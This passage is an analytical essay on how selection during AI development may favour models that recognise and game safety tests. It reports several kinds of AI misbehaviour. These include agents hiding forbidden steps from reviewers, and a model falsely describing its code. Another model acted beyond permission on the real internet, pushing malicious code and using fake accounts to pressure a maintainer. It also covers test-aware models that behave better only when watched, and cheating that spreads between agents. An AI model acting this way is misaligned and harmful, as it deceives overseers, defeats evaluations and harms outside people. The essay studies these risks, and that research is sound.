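The winning methods closed between 26 percent (for sycophancy) and 96 percent (for reward hacking) of the gap. These figures are somewhat too high, because the best of 150 noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the top score would be about eight points too high.

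To check whether the gains were real, the team hid one benchmark for each kind of misbehavior from the agents and did not use it to rank the methods. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this benchmark in all ten cases. The best methods also reduced misbehavior in almost every comparison based on simulated conversations. But when the agents optimized a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over to others. Searching with tests can therefore produce real improvement, at least in small models and with varied tests.

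The search meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, with training methods rather than models as the individuals. Methods differ, agents imitate the highest-ranked ones, and later methods reuse code from earlier ones. In an experiment on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent when the agents could not read one another's results, though the team ran each version only once. But every method starts from the same untrained model, so a flaw hidden in one trained model cannot pass to the next through its parameters the way a mutation passes to a daughter cell.

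The methods also varied less than their number suggests. Of those for sycophancy, 98 percent used the same basic approach, taken from the research literature. MacDermott's calculation for choosing with a detector assumed independent ideas, but these methods were far from independent.

The team found 39 cases of agents trying to cheat, 2.4 percent of the total, and excluded them. In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the reviewer. Only one case, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three of its ranking. Chen and colleagues caution that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so a more determined one might be harder to catch.

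The trained models had only about two to seven billion parameters and may have been less able than the most capable models to recognize a test. The team also did not check whether the improvements would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

A smaller experiment more closely resembled how companies build new models. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After more than 50 attempts in about 60 hours, the best data closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The team used the same kind of simulated conversation to guide the search and measure the result, so the measurement was not an independent check. But they rejected any data that made the model more likely to recognize tests, which blocks the first strategy Ofria's organisms used.

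### From Claude Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

Successive releases from one company, such as Anthropic's recent Claude Mythos models, also form a line of descent. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. According to AISI (2026), in the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge into accepting the code. No harm resulted.

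Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and AISI found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. Mythos 5.2 followed in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of attempts on average, on a set of tasks designed to tempt models into cheating. The next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30 percent. When Fable 5.2 cheated, it sometimes falsely described what its code did.

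Mythos 5.2 also seems to recognize tests more often than earlier models. A model can do this without mentioning it, so Anthropic examined the models' internal activity for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, lists how often it found such signs:

| Model | Share of test transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
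| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a wider trend. In AISI's tests of unreleased models, several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

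Selection could explain why misbehavior fell while awareness of being tested rose. A developer who keeps the versions that do well in tests will also keep any that behave well only in tests. If this happens at every release, models should misbehave less in tests and recognize tests more often, as Ofria's organisms did.

In a further experiment, peralice found behavior of this kind in a task that offered a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of attempts without it and 53 percent with it. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used only one task. peralice calls the work very tentative.

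Other explanations fit the same facts. A more capable model may be better at noticing unrealistic details. If so, the same trend should appear at other companies, and AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports it at OpenAI. But OpenAI also tests its models and could be selecting in the same way. Gradient descent could also have trained a single model to behave well whenever a task looks like a test, without anyone discarding another version.

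Anthropic's training may also have made the model better behaved in general. Even without the added line, Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1, although it may still have suspected it was being tested. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of training or because they recognize tests.

A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created AISI's test and found that Mythos 5 often used invalid reasoning to conclude that the people it was attacking were simulated. They advise counting such attacks as evidence of misalignment anyway. Developers who do this will reject models that take a suspected test as permission to misbehave and keep those that become more cautious.

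A list of releases cannot show whether selection has favored models that recognize tests, because it leaves out the versions that Anthropic rejected. If selection has had this effect, the versions Anthropic kept should recognize tests more often than equally capable versions it rejected, and their good behavior should depend more on that recognition. Anthropic could check this by comparing the two groups on tasks with and without signs of a test.

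### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that run on the same model have identical parameters, but they can still change one another's behavior. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, most of them with the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and required the agent to report a task it could not complete. In most experiments, the agent could open a record of its teammates' code.

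| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No work by teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |

The figures come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. In the experiments where an automatic check applied the labels, most agents copied a cheat even when the check had marked it as rejected.

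Vaid suggests two reasons for the copying. First, agents may take the acceptance of a teammate's cheat as permission to cheat. After reading one sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that did not see the sentence. Second, the teammate's code shows how to pass a test that honest code always fails. It shows this even when it is rejected, which would explain why rejection gave so little protection.

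A warning from an honest agent worked better if it came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record did not show whether a cheat had been accepted, compared with 82 percent when the record showed that it had.

Not every model copied the cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so which models copy cheats most may depend on the setting.

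In one experiment, Vaid connected 256 agents in a network, where each could see the code of six neighbors, and planted a single cheater. When honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planting to 30 percent three rounds later. A resistant clone spreads through a tumor by leaving more descendants than other cells, but these cheaters left no more successors than honest agents, because each place in the network had one agent in every round, however that agent behaved. The covariance term in the Price equation, which measures selection, is therefore zero, and the increase comes entirely from agents changing their behavior.

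The change also faded quickly. On a second problem in the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem. Unlike a resistance mutation, which a daughter cell inherits and keeps, the change depended on the agents still being able to see the example.

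Copying also calls for a different remedy, because shutting down a cheating agent leaves its code where other agents can read it, whereas killing a resistant cell with a drug destroys the cell's mutation too. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

Copied behavior could still become heritable if an operator copied a successful agent along with its memory, or if a developer trained the next model on accepted work that includes cheats. Vaid considers it an open question whether this would cause lasting misalignment. Lewontin accepted culture as a form of inheritance, so his conditions also allow the cheats themselves to be treated as the individuals. Accepted cheats leave more copies than rejected ones, even though no agent reproduces.

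### Natural selection or domestication

In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will favor selfish AIs, meaning AIs that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. He expects AIs to vary, people to copy the successful ones, and companies and armed forces to compete to use whatever works best. An agent that will break the law when it can avoid being caught has more options than one that never breaks it, so it may win more often. Animals sometimes evolve to help relatives or partners who return the favor, but Hendrycks doubts that kinship or reciprocity would lead advanced AIs to help people. AI generations could also be very short, leaving people little time to react.

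The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine* that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets them, and has produced many obedient and gentle animals because breeders kept aggressive dogs from reproducing. They argue that Hendrycks's conclusion depends on blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. AI is instead a domesticated population, because developers decide which models to build, release and withdraw. What evolves therefore depends on what the breeders want. This does not make AI safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight and armies may want lethal AI.

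Boudry and Friederich also draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. Engineers can plan large changes instead of waiting for small random ones, and they borrow ideas from competing products, so lineages mix. Both practices make AI development less like the evolution of wild animals or tumor cells.

Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that a selfish AI could work out which traits its developers want and fake them. They reply that the AI would already have to be selfish to do this, so the objection doesn't explain how it became selfish. For natural selection to be responsible, AIs would also have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without developers responding effectively, and Boudry and Friederich know of no convincing reason to expect that.

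Ofria's organisms weaken the first part of this reply. They had no goals and no awareness of being bred, and Ofria controlled which mutants could reproduce, yet they evolved to evade his test. Domestication favors whatever passes the breeder's inspection, which may differ from what the breeder wants. The second part holds up better, because Ofria noticed that replication rates were rising and eventually stopped the increase. He could measure replication in the main population as well as in the test. Dog breeders also see their animals every day, but an AI developer may depend on tests to find rare or hidden misbehavior.

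Eicher's simulation shows how much depends on the quality of the inspection. Selecting more strongly for high test scores made little difference: in one version, between 19 and 21 percent of the final beliefs were deceptive at every strength tried. The correlation between a belief's test score and its true value, ρ, mattered far more. Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

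1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

Even when the correlation is 0.8, this gives about 10 percent.

Eicher also tried improving the inspection from one generation to the next. A better evaluator alone lowered the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but it also lowered the models' test scores, which a company might not accept. Changing only the questions, to target common deceptive beliefs, slightly lowered the models' true value. Combining both changes with random mutations in the models' beliefs lowered the deceptive share by 8.7 points with no significant loss in test scores. These results apply only to the simulation, but they suggest that improving a poor test helps more than applying it more strictly.

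Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could well favor selfishness in AIs that "go feral," as domestic animals do when they escape and breed on their own. Such AIs would copy themselves without supervision and compete for money and computing power. Boudry and Friederich think the outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and they point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and making altered copies of itself. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a more capable model, but the researchers set the tests and the rules for rejecting a candidate, so the models were still domesticated by this standard.
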